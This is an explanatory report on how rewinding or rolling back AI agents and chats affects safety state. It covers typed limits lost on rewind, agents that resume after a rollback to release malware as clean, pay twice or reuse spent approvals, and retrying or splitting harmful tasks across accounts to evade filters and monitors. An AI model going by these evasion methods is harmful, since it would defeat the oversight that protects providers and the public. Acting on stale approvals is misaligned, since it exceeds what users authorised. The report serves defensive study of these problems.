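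This restriction does little harm if it survives a rewind. A user who rewinds after 15 blocks would reach the pause after five more, and approving the next action would restart auto mode.

Limits that the user types into the chat work differently. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks Claude from uploading its changes to the shared copy of the project. This limit is recomputed state, because the classifier finds it by rereading the transcript before each action and Claude Code doesn't save it as a rule. Compaction shortens a long conversation by summarising older messages, and Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear if this removes the message that stated it. Rewinding the conversation to before that message should have the same effect.

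For example, Priya asks Claude Code to redesign a form and then adds, "Don't push until I've reviewed it." She dislikes the result, rewinds to her first prompt and asks for a simpler form. The rewind removes her second message from the transcript, including the instruction not to push. By default, auto mode allows pushes to the repository Claude is working in, so Claude could push the new form before she has seen it. If she rewound only to the second message, she would see the instruction again, because Claude Code puts the selected prompt back in the input box.

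A rewind can also restore a limit. If Priya later wrote "You can push now" and then rewound past that message, her earlier instruction would be the latest one in the transcript, and the classifier should block pushes again.

An approval typed into the chat should disappear with its message, but an approval given by clicking "don't ask again" probably stays. The table shows what should happen if a Claude Code user rewinds the conversation to before each item arose.

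| Safety state | Where Claude Code finds it | After the rewind |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't ask again" for a shell command | Settings file | Probably stays |
| "Allow for this session" | Running program | Probably stays |
| Permission mode | Running program | Probably stays |
| Total number of blocked actions | Running session | Probably stays |
| Approval typed into the chat | Transcript | Should disappear |
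| Limit typed into the chat | Transcript | Should disappear |

A rewind tends to keep permissions that people granted by clicking, but it tends to lose limits they typed in the conversation. For a limit that must last, Anthropic recommends a rule that always blocks the action or always requires approval first. Such a rule doesn't depend on the transcript, but Anthropic notes that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" doesn't match a push that Claude writes another way.

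Users can also write limits in CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file, which the classifier reads. But if Priya asked Claude to add a limit there, restoring the code to an earlier checkpoint would probably remove it, because the added line would be one of Claude's file edits.

### How a correct rollback becomes unsafe

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a rollback works as designed and the agent then continues. In the main example, an agent has to remove malware from a project before release. It deletes the malware, scans the project and records that the scan found nothing. The user then restores the files to a checkpoint from before the cleanup. This brings the malware back, but the agent still has the record of a clean scan, so it may release the infected project as safe. The checkpoint and the scan result are both genuine, but they belong to different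 versions of the files.

Wu and colleagues looked at 12 systems and found three common recovery boundaries. Some checkpoints save the framework's records, such as messages and the list of finished tasks. Others save the project's files. The broadest save a whole virtual computer, including its memory and running programs.

Their model treats an agent as a set of parts that change independently. A checkpoint saves the state of some parts. After a rollback, the agent continues from a combination of three things:

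X = (C, R, W)

C is the saved state of the parts inside the recovery boundary. R is the state of the parts outside it, which may be newer than the checkpoint or, after a crash, older. W is the current state of the outside world. The rewound transcript T′, defined earlier, belongs to C, and any stored safety state that the rewind does not change belongs to R.

The rollback is safe only if it preserves what Wu and colleagues call execution continuity, which means that the decisions, assumptions and effects that matter for security fit together as they would in some valid history without a rollback. The malware example fails because no such history contains both the infected files and a clean scan of them. Continuity can also fail at the agent's next step. If the agent pays an approved bill and is then rewound to just before the payment, the restored state is valid in itself, but continuing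 from it pays the bill twice.

### Five ways to break continuity

Wu and colleagues describe five failures that an attacker can exploit. All five can occur even when the checkpoint is intact and the rollback software works correctly.

**Missing internal state.** The checkpoint leaves out something the agent will rely on. In the malware example, it covers the files but not the scan result. The system may also replace the missing part with an older version. For example, an agent validates a deployment file, and the checkpoint includes the record of that validation but not the file. After a crash, the system rebuilds the file from its original template. The agent still has the record, so it deploys a file that it never validated.

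In an **inconsistent checkpoint**, the restored parts come from different moments. For example, an agent might repair a security hole, test the file and note that the tests passed. If a rollback then restores the conversation from after the tests but the file from before the repair, the agent may submit the vulnerable file. Users of Cline and Claude Code can cause a similar mismatch by restoring the files without the conversation.

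Rewinding an agent can restore state that was correct when the product saved it but is now out of date. For example, an agent has a list of employees who may receive confidential documents, and one of them is removed from it after leaving the company. A rollback brings back the old list, and the agent sends the next document to someone who no longer works there.

After a rollback, an agent can repeat a step and get a different result. Suppose an agent tests a program with a random selection of tests before releasing it. The first selection reveals a defect, but the agent crashes before saving the result. After the rollback, the second selection misses the defect, and the agent releases the program. The same failure can let an approval for one course of action apply to another. Repeated rollbacks would also give the agent repeated tries.

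**Forgotten external effects.** A rollback can erase the agent's record of something it did outside the product. Suppose an agent requests a new access key for a cloud service and crashes before it can note the key's identifier. After the rollback, it requests another key and manages that one properly, but the first key stays active and nobody keeps track of it.

Wu and colleagues built attacks on three agent systems to show that the failures can cause real damage. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, released an infected project as clean. An agent built with the LangGraph framework paid an invoice twice on one approval. Cline applied a mail-forwarding rule to a real mailbox, although the user had authorised it only for a disposable test mailbox. Cline had restored its own task, but the mail service still had the real mailbox selected.

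According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Hermes checkpoints are off by default because they take up storage and most users never roll back. This limits how many people the Hermes failure could affect.

### How often the failures occurred

Wu and colleagues also measured the failures on 347 tasks from two collections of agent tests, TerminalBench and AgentBench. The tasks included software engineering, database work and chores in a simulated household. Agents running on the DeepSeek-v4 model did every task in each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, the researchers restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the relevant steps.

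Internal state was missing in 67.2% of the runs, and the checkpoint was inconsistent in 28.2%. The outside world had changed in a relevant way in 11.4%. The replay differed in 67.7%, and the agent forgot an external effect in 2.3%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a single run could have several failures.

The next table gives each system's rates, calculated from the published counts. CrewAI is another framework, and E2B provides isolated virtual computers for agents.

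| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent checkpoint | Changed outside world | Different replay | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

The first two columns follow from what each system saves. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's records but not the files, so something is nearly always missing, although the saved records come from one moment and agree with each other. Hermes and Cline also restore files, which then have to match the conversation. Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, however old the checkpoint is. Cline can restore the two separately. Wu and colleagues don't specify which of Cline's options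 they used for this measurement, and restoring both together might have given a lower rate.

E2B did best because it saves files and memory together. The first failure could still happen in a product that uses E2B but stores the agent's conversation outside the virtual computer. A snapshot of a computer also can't restore a mailbox or a bank account.

The low rates in the last column mostly reflect the choice of tasks, few of which involved lasting changes to an outside service. The zeros for a changed outside world also need caution, because Cline's rate was zero even though the attack on Cline relied on this failure. The researchers attribute CrewAI's zero to its saving a checkpoint at the start of a task, before the agent has learned anything about the outside world. Elsewhere they write that CrewAI saved after each completed task, so this explanation is incomplete.

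### What counted as a security failure

Wu and colleagues counted state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. If an agent did a household chore differently after a rollback and got a different result, that could count as a security failure. The high rates therefore measure how often a rollback disturbs a task, whether or not the disturbance is dangerous.

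This matters most when a replay differs from the first attempt. Users often rewind because they want a different result. A different replay is dangerous only if something from the first attempt, such as an approval, still applies to the second, or if someone keeps retrying until a check passes. The 67.7% figure doesn't separate these cases from harmless variation.

The researchers checked every run by hand and found that their automated method was right in 98.7% of the failures it reported. This confirms that the method applied the definition correctly, but the definition is still as broad.

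A smaller test gives better evidence of danger. The researchers built attacks around 30 of the confirmed failures, and all 30 worked. They assumed the user had installed a malicious skill, a set of instructions that extends what an agent can do. An attacker in that position already has a lot of influence over the agent, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary rewind would cause the same harm by itself.

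The tests also leave out the user. Someone who restores files to their state before a malware cleanup may well remember that this brings the malware back, and could tell the agent to scan again. Users are less likely to remember this after a long session, or if the agent did the cleanup while they were away.

Judging by the transcripts, agents could easily improve their notes by naming specific versions and times. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the transcripts whose meaning depended on the situation, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. After a rollback, "now" refers to a later time than it did when the agent wrote it. An agent that records "version 14 passed the scan at 10:32" instead of "the current version is clean" has a chance to notice that the files have changed.

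### Acting first or recording first

Developers can't solve the problem of external effects by changing the order in which an agent acts and saves its record. If the agent makes a payment and crashes before recording it, it will pay again after the rollback. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, it will continue as if it had paid.

Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows (30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources) with the agent acting before recording and with it recording before acting. Each time, they forced a failure between the two steps and resumed from the latest checkpoint. An action was repeated or skipped in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first.

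The test deliberately placed the failure at the worst possible moment, so these figures don't estimate how often agents pay twice in practice. But they show that the choice of order rarely helps once a crash falls in the gap, a problem database researchers have known about for decades. The outside service has to help, for example by detecting and ignoring repeated requests.

Some coding agents don't automatically repeat actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't rerun a tool call that a crash interrupted when the user resumes the session. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, returns to the point before a tool call and proposes the call again. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that the user can then run it, change it or ignore it. The user still has to know whether the action already happened. If an agent crashed while sending an invoice, the proposal to send it looks the same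 whether or not the customer has received it.

### Repeated payments and spent approvals

Many services guard against accidental repeats. The client attaches a unique reference to each request, and the service ignores a second request with the same reference. This works for ordinary programs, which send an identical request when they retry. A language model writes the request from scratch and may give it a different reference, so the service may not recognise the repeat.

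In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Code running on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and a simulated bank that detected duplicate references. They placed the checkpoint just before a payment. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without one. The researchers call this failure action replay.

The ten-out-of-ten result is clear, but the set-up made it likely, because the agent created a random reference after the checkpoint and random references almost never repeat. If a program created the reference before the checkpoint and attached it to the payment, instead of relying on the model to copy it, the bank could recognise the repeated payment.

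Zheng and colleagues also tested approvals that an agent can use only once. In their example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. The agent receives a single-use token, a code that proves it has permission, and deletes the data. If someone then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, the agent has the token again and no memory of using it. A service that checks only whether the token is genuine will accept it again, even to delete a different customer's data. The researchers call this authority resurrection.

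The reused token worked in both trials where the server kept no record of spent tokens. When the server kept a record, it rejected every attempt. Although two trials are few, the result follows from how the server works, because a genuine token stays genuine after it is used. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored a snapshot.

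A rewind can restore a spent token to the agent even though the server still records it as spent. A "don't ask again" permission in Claude Code is the opposite case, since it remains after a rewind because the rewind doesn't touch it.

The paper also collects complaints about 12 agent products and frameworks. They describe tools running twice when LangGraph resumed, CrewAI resending emails, and an undo in the code editor Cursor reversing the work of unrelated agents. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The complaints show that repeated actions are a common problem, but some don't involve rewinding. In one, Claude Code ran a tool twice after the user approved it.

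### Replay or fork

ACRFence is also the name of the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It would sit between the agent and its tools and keep a log of every action that can't be reversed. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log and choose one of three responses:

- If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without repeating the action. The researchers call this a replay.
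- If the request differs in a way that matters, such as a new recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier record. To continue, the user or agent has to start an explicit new branch, called a fork.
- If the request would reuse a spent token, ACRFence tells the agent so before the agent sends it.

In the payment example, the second request would have a new reference but the same amount and recipient. ACRFence would return the receipt for the first payment, and the agent would continue as if it had just paid. If the user had rewound to pay someone else, the fork would make that choice visible. The log would have to be outside the recovery boundary so that a rewind couldn't erase ACRFence's record of the first payment.

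Zheng and colleagues didn't build ACRFence, so their experiments demonstrate the failures but not that the remedy works. They acknowledge that the model that does the comparing could make mistakes or that an attacker could fool it. ACRFence could also make mistakes in ordinary business, where a company may owe the same supplier the same amount for two different invoices. If the agent paid the first and then restored a checkpoint, ACRFence might mistake the second for a repeat and return the old receipt, leaving the second invoice unpaid.

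Telling the agent that a token has been spent is also weak protection if the user rewound the agent on purpose and is now giving it instructions. The server's record of spent tokens stopped every reuse in the experiment, and it works whether or not the agent or its user cooperates.

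## What could attackers gain if undo cleared all safety state?

If undo cleared all safety state, attackers could retry a blocked request as often as they liked and erase the history that reveals a harmful task spread over many chats. Most of this gain would come from clearing account records. Clearing a conversation's flag or reversing its switch to a fallback model would help much less, because opening a new chat usually does the same thing and the classifiers still check the next request.

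### How retries add up

Suppose a filter misses a harmful request with probability q, and each try is independent of the others. The filter catches all k tries with probability (1 − q)^k, so the probability that it misses at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If each try has a 1% chance of getting past the filter (q = 1%), an attacker who can try 100 times without penalty has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the provider suspends the account after five tries, the chance is 4.9%. Getting past the filter isn't always enough, since the model may still refuse or give a wrong answer.

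*Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) reports that some published multi-turn attacks already delete refused turns from the conversation and try again. A count of refused turns kept outside the transcript still limits such an attacker, provided that deleting a turn doesn't lower the count.

Real tries aren't independent, so the 63% is a reference point, not a forecast. Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. If a filter always gave the same verdict on the same words, 100 identical tries would have no better chance than one. But attackers can change their wording and learn from each refusal, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. In simulations in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), attackers who kept to one approach had a median success rate of 47.2%, while those who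 learned from which requests the service allowed or blocked reached 99.4%.

An attacker can get more tries by opening new accounts. With 20 accounts and five tries on each, the attacker has 100 tries, which brings the chance back to 63%. Waiting also helps the attacker if the count expires. Five tries a month on a single account add up to 60 tries in a year and a 45% chance.

### Passcode counters on phones

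Phones have long faced the same problem. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, so a phone has to limit guesses. On the iPhone 5c, the wait after repeated wrong guesses rose from a few seconds to an hour, and owners could set the phone to delete its data after the tenth. Ten different guesses at a random code have a 0.1% chance of success.

The limit on passcode guesses works only if the phone keeps an accurate count. In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, Skorobogatov (2016) showed that restoring an earlier copy of the phone's memory also restored the earlier count. He could enter six guesses, put the old memory back and enter six more. Each round took about 90 seconds, so trying every four-digit code would take about 40 hours. The equipment cost less than $100. Earlier that year, the FBI director had told reporters that the method didn't work.

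This is a rollback attack, in which someone gains something forbidden by returning a system to a genuine but outdated state. The phone accepted the old memory because it couldn't detect that a newer version had existed, so Skorobogatov didn't have to break its encryption or forge any data.

Each wrong passcode guess rules out one code, so the chance of success rises steadily to 100%, whereas an attacker repeating independent tries against a filter never quite reaches certainty. Longer codes gave more protection, since guessing a six-digit code would have needed more than 160,000 restores of the same chip, which would probably have worn it out before the attacker found the code.

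One general defence is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. The system saves the counter's value with each copy of its state and rejects any copy whose number is out of date. The counter has to be kept where the attacker can't restore an old value. Memoir (Bryan Parno and colleagues, 2011) uses a security chip's protected memory to hold a short fingerprint of the requests so far, which serves the same purpose. ROTE (Sinisa Matetic and colleagues, 2017) spreads its counters over several machines, so rolling back one machine leaves the newer number on the others.

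In an AI product, the transcript is like the phone's memory chip, because API developers hold a copy and can send back an older version. The provider's account records are like the protected counter. Users can't roll back a count on the provider's servers themselves, but if the provider lowered it after every edit, they could roll it back by editing. The server's list of used approvals in the previous section worked because rewinding the agent didn't change it either.

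### The cost to harmless users

A counter that survives undo also counts the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a harmless user sends 2,000 messages a month and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The user would get an average of two flags a month. If the mistakes are independent, the number of flags approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of five or more in a month is about 5%.

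The next table shows how the choice of limit affects both groups, assuming that the filter misses 1% of an attacker's tries and the count restarts each month.

| Flags before suspension | Attacker's chance of getting through first | Harmless users suspended each month, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 323,000 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 52,700 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 46 |

Raising the limit from five to ten roughly doubles the attacker's chance, but it cuts the number of harmless people suspended by a factor of more than 1,000. It also makes a suspension much better evidence of wrongdoing. If there are 100 attackers for every million harmless users, and every attacker reaches the limit, the change raises the share of suspended users who are attackers from 0.2% to about two-thirds.

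A counter that never expired would be much harsher. The same harmless user would average 24 flags a year and typically reach five in the third month. Expiry therefore protects people who use the product a lot, though it also gives a patient attacker more tries.

These figures make counters look better than they are, because false positives cluster. A security researcher with a 1% false-positive rate would average 20 flags a month and would almost certainly reach ten. A single piece of text can also trigger many flags. If every failure in the blocked Claude Code sessions described earlier had counted towards a limit of five, some users could have reached it within minutes.

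### A history for each user

A count of flags gives each one equal weight and misses requests that no filter flags. A provider can learn more from a history of each user's requests, which matters when an attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a systematic review of multi-turn attacks, that some harmful intent is visible only across a whole conversation, or across several. Their experiments covered attacks within one conversation, and they base their case for looking across conversations on analysis of published methods.

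The attacker gets an answer to each part of the task, so there is no refusal to retry. Instead, as with deleted chats, an edit that also cleared the provider's history would help the attacker by hiding the pattern, and the attacker would still have the answers.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested keeping a history of each user's requests, using simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. A history of only the most recent requests was easy to defeat, because enough harmless messages pushed the suspicious ones out. They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model judge them together.

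They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Adding the history raised a large judge model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller model they had trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the history helped more when the judge could reason about it.

The harmless users also asked about sensitive subjects such as biology, which made the test harder. However, the provider could trace every request to the right user, which made it easier. Even with the improved history, mixing in many harmless requests still caused more false alarms.

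### Tasks split across accounts

An attacker who uses several accounts leaves only part of the pattern in each account's history. In an attack that Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this automatically. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the requests together and decides whether to block the current one.

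With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for a standard monitor that caused the same number of false alarms. Its advantage was larger with only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one. Both monitors wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. Someone who had 200 harmless conversations a month would therefore be wrongly refused in about three of them, which is a lot if each refusal counts towards a suspension.

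Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. Changing user IDs gave them a clean account history, but the monitor often still recognised their repeated attempts because they reused variations of the same attack. The exercise also showed that an early version of the monitor kept ambiguous examples for too long, which caused many false alarms. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and passing only the most suspicious examples to the judge.

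*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further and ignored user identity. It compares each request with all earlier ones to find parts of the same harmful task. In its test, it caught more than 76% of the split-up tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

Four months later, a paper with the same first author reached a much bleaker conclusion. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including TwinGate and a version of the monitor that groups requests across accounts, on 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. Policies were allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks within these limits, and TwinGate blocked nothing at settings that met them.

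The two results for TwinGate are compatible. Its designers trained and tested it on similar material, while the later study used it on new tasks without retraining and deliberately included many harmless users who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. A filter can recognise what a request is for, but not whether someone will combine the answer with answers from other accounts. The limits on false alarms also matter, since the earlier monitor's rate of 1.47% would have been too high.

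The study also shows that a single retry can defeat a defence that looks strong. In a set-up that favoured the defender, attackers' first attempts succeeded 8.75% of the time against one detector and 0% against another. After one retry, the success rate against both was about 99%.

Sun and colleagues also calculated what an ideal defender could do. In the best case, harmless users keep recognisable accounts and the attack comes from new ones, so the defender can be more suspicious of new accounts. If the attacker has only one attempt, the defender can stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same functionality. If the attacker can retry and the defender may block 1% of those harmless requests, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. When harmless requests also come from new accounts, the defender can't distinguish them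 from attacks.

The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers chose how many harmless users wanted the same things, so the percentages don't describe any real service. But on any service, better analysis of the requests can't reveal who is behind an account, so a provider needs other evidence or a way to make new accounts and retries expensive.

### Making retries expensive

Opening a new account after a ban works as a reset, even though the product doesn't offer one. OpenAI tries to detect banned users who return, but it did not find the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account until after the attack. Imperfect detection can still slow attackers down.

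*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could measure how much bans delay attackers. The developer suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, bans them if they continue, and checks identities to make new accounts hard to get. Testers try to get past the filters, and each time they would have been banned, the developer adds hours to their recorded time instead of locking them out. A second group of testers measures how many hours it takes to get a replacement account.

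Suppose each account allows five tries and replacing an account takes three hours. An attacker who needs 100 tries has to replace the account 19 times, which takes 57 hours. If an edit cleared the count of tries, the attacker could make all 100 on the first account without that delay. The delay also gives the developer time to respond. In this example, the developer retrains the filters every 24 hours on the attacks it has found, so a slow attacker has to get past several versions.

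Companies can also charge for refused requests. Anthropic normally doesn't charge for a request that its classifiers refuse before the model produces any output, but it makes an exception for three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards "at scale". The rule also applies in the Claude apps, where Anthropic describes the target as "coordinated attacks".

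A charge for each refused request remains after the user edits the conversation, and it also applies to new accounts. It doesn't require a threshold for how many refusals are too many. Suppose each refusal costs one cent and the filter misses 1% of an attacker's tries. The attacker pays an average of 99 cents in refusals before one request gets through. A harmless user with two false positives a month pays two cents, which is a much smaller injustice than losing the account.

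One success for 99 cents is still cheap. The charge better deters someone who needs thousands of successes, such as a company collecting Claude's reasoning to train its own model. At these invented prices, 10,000 successes would cost about $9,900 in refusal charges alone. The charge deters less in biology, where a single dangerous answer could be enough, so bans and identity checks matter more there.

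Anthropic chose the three categories because its classifiers made few mistakes in them as of September 2026. Cybersecurity isn't one of them, and Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity work. If Anthropic charged for those refusals, it would mostly be charging people who defend computer systems. Refused cybersecurity requests still count against a developer's rate limits, which cap how much they can send in a given period. This slows an attacker, but the allowance refills over time.

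## How do version control and databases decide what a rollback restores?

Version control and databases mostly roll back changes that nobody else has seen or relied on. Once someone else has seen or relied on a change, these systems usually keep it and add a new change that cancels it. Their designers also exempt a few things from rollback, such as logs and counters. AI products need similar rules for flags, approvals and violation counts, but some of these methods depend on assumptions that don't hold for chatbots or agents.

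### Reset, revert and the reflog in Git

Git, the version control system most programmers use, stores a project as a series of commits. Each commit is a saved version of the files, linked to the one before it. A branch is a label that points to the latest commit in a line of work and moves forward with each new commit.

Suppose Nadia makes commits A, B and C and then decides that C was a mistake. She can reset the branch, which moves its label back to B. According to Git's manual, a reset leaves the files in her working folder alone by default, but a "hard" reset overwrites them with the older version. Or she can revert C, and Git saves the opposite change as a new commit, D, with a message that names C.

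Git also keeps a reflog, a list of where each branch label has pointed.

| What Nadia does | Commits on the branch | Positions in the reflog |
|---|---|---|
| Makes three commits | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Then resets to B | A, B | A, B, C, B |
| Or reverts C instead | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

The reset takes C off the branch but adds a line to the reflog, so Nadia can still recover C. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or 30 if the branch no longer leads to the commit. Git's *Reset Demystified* warns that a hard reset is one of the few commands that destroy data. If Nadia had edited a file without committing it, the reset would overwrite her edits, and she couldn't recover them from the reflog.

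The choice between reset and revert depends on whether anyone else has the commit. Git's manual tells users not to permanently discard commits they have already given to somebody. If a colleague has a copy of C, Nadia's reset doesn't remove it from his computer, and their histories no longer match. A revert reaches him as an ordinary new commit.

Reverting a merge can also affect later merges. If Nadia merges a colleague's branch into hers and then reverts the merge, the colleague's changes disappear from her files, but Git still counts those commits as merged. If she later merges the same branch again, she gets only the commits made since the first merge, which, according to Git's manual, "may or may not be what you want".

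Resetting a Git branch to an earlier commit restores the state stored in commits but leaves other state in the repository, such as the reflog, in place. The same information can therefore survive or disappear depending on where it is stored. For example, a coding agent might write a "don't ask again" rule to a settings file in the project folder. A hard reset to a commit made before the rule was added removes the rule if Git tracks the file and normally leaves it if Git doesn't, without anyone having decided whether the approval should outlast the reset.

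### Transactions and sequences in PostgreSQL

A database groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. *Transactions*, part of the manual for the PostgreSQL database, gives the example of a $100 payment from Alice to Bob. The payment changes their balances and the totals for their bank branches. If the program finds a problem before it commits the transaction, it can roll back, leaving all the balances unchanged.

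The program can also set a savepoint partway through. In the manual's example, it takes $100 from Alice, sets a savepoint and credits Bob. The money should have gone to Wally, so the program rolls back to the savepoint and credits Wally instead. The change to Alice's balance remains because it came before the savepoint.

Editing a chat message is similar in that the product keeps everything before the edit and drops what came after. But PostgreSQL hides an open transaction's changes from everybody else until the program commits them, so nobody else ever sees Bob with an extra $100. In a chat, the classifier processes the message as soon as the user sends it, and the product may save a flag before the user thinks of editing it. By then the message is more like a committed transaction than an open one.

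PostgreSQL exempts sequences from rollback. A sequence generates unique numbers, such as order numbers in a shop. Suppose one customer's transaction takes number 42 and another's takes 43, and then the first customer's payment fails. The first transaction rolls back, but 42 stays unused and the next order gets 44.

PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* explains that a sequence keeps its new value after a rollback so that transactions don't have to wait for each other. To guarantee numbers without gaps, the database would have to hold up a second customer's order until the first was final. A missing number therefore isn't a record of wrongdoing. Some state that survives an edit in an AI product may have an equally ordinary explanation. If a provider doesn't restore a user's message allowance after an edit, the user shouldn't conclude that it is punishing them.

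A sequence keeps its new value after a rollback, but it may return to its earlier value if the database crashes before the transaction commits. Lane, in *pgsql*, a notice of a change to the manual, explained that some people had wrongly taken "never rolled back" to mean that the new value was permanent at once. A user with the right privilege can also set a sequence to any value. For both reasons, sequences are weaker than the monotonic counters that protect against rollback attacks.

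Anthropic's BetaFallbackState object may have a similar weakness. Editing the conversation doesn't clear it, but restarting the developer's program probably does, unless the developer has saved it.

### Audit entries in Oracle

Sometimes a developer wants to keep a record of a change even if the change is rolled back. Oracle's database has autonomous transactions for this. One transaction starts another that commits independently, so rolling back the first does not undo the second. Oracle's *Autonomous Transactions* suggests using them to log events and to count retries.

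In one of Oracle's examples, every change to an employee's salary triggers an autonomous transaction that adds a line to a log. A user raises employee 115's salary by 5%, from 3,100 to 3,255, and commits the change. The user then raises employee 116's salary from 2,900 to 3,045 and rolls the change back, but both raises appear in the log.

The log in this example has columns for the employee, the date and the two salaries, but none for whether the raise went through. Someone who read only the log would think employee 116 earns 3,045. An audit entry that survives a rollback is therefore misleading unless it records the rollback. A provider's record of a flagged message would be misleading in the same way if it left out that the user had withdrawn the message a few seconds later.

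When the first transaction resumes, Oracle by default lets it read the entry that the autonomous one wrote. Under the stricter SERIALIZABLE setting, it can't read the entry, although other transactions can. A chatbot user whose message caused a hidden flag is in much the same position, because the provider's systems can read the flag but the user can't.

### Logging the undo in ARIES

A database that crashes during a rollback needs a record of which changes it has already reversed. ARIES, a recovery method that C. Mohan and colleagues published in 1992, keeps that record by logging reversals as well as the original changes. Each time the database reverses a change, it writes a compensation log record, which describes the reversal and points to the next change to reverse.

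Suppose the payment from Alice to Bob has to be rolled back, and the database crashes halfway.

| Log entry | Change | Next entry to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's balance falls by $100 | |
| 2 | Bob's balance rises by $100 | |
| 3 | Reversal of entry 2: Bob's balance falls by $100 | Entry 1 |
| | Crash and restart | |
| 4 | Reversal of entry 1: Alice's balance rises by $100 | None |

After the restart, the database first repeats any logged changes that hadn't reached the disk, including the reversal in entry 3. It then follows the pointer in entry 3 and reverses entry 1. It never reverses a reversal, so it makes progress no matter how often it crashes. Without entry 3, it might take a second $100 from Bob.

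An AI provider could make the same mistake when it corrects a violation count. Say a user wins an appeal and the provider's program lowers the count from three to two, then crashes before marking the appeal as finished. If the program starts again, it lowers the count to one. If it had saved the lower count in the same step as an entry recording that the appeal had removed the flag, it would find the entry after restarting and leave the count at two. Without the entry, staff would also be unable to explain later why the count had changed.

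### Compensating actions in sagas

An ordinary transaction is a poor fit for a task that takes hours, because it may lock data that other people need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed dividing such a task into shorter transactions that commit one at a time. If a later step fails, the database runs compensating transactions to amend what the earlier ones did.

Call the steps T₁ to Tₙ and their compensating transactions C₁, C₂ and so on. If every step succeeds, the database runs

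T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

If the task stops after step j, it runs

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

A travel agency might book a flight, then a hotel, then find that no hire cars are left. It cancels the hotel and then the flight, but the customer may still have to pay a cancellation fee, and someone else who wanted the last seat on the plane may have gone by train. Compensation leads to an acceptable outcome, which may differ from the situation before the task began.

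Overturning a ban is a compensating action of this kind. It restores the account but doesn't undo the weeks the user spent without it or any deadline they missed during that time.

Somebody also has to write the compensating action in advance, and some steps have no good one. An agent's developer could pair a payment with a refund request, but if the agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, the best available compensation is probably another email asking them to delete it.

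### The output commit problem

Where no good compensation exists, a system has to be careful before it acts. If it recovers by going back to a checkpoint, it shouldn't release an output that the recovery might contradict. Researchers on crash recovery call this the output commit problem and usually trace it to a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini. A 2002 survey by Elnozahy and colleagues gives the example of a cash machine, which can't take back the money it has dispensed.

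Suppose a bank's system saves a checkpoint at noon and logs the messages it receives, so that it can rebuild later states from the checkpoint. At 12:05 a cash machine pays out $200, and at 12:06 the system crashes. If the log is missing the last few minutes, the system may recover to a state in which the withdrawal never happened. To prevent this, before releasing the money, the system must save everything it needs to rebuild the 12:05 state, which makes the customer wait slightly longer.

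PostgreSQL applies the same principle by writing a transaction's changes to disk before it reports the transaction complete, so a crash can't erase the record of a withdrawal just after the customer leaves with the cash. Its documentation also advises developers to commit a transaction before using a sequence number from it outside the database.

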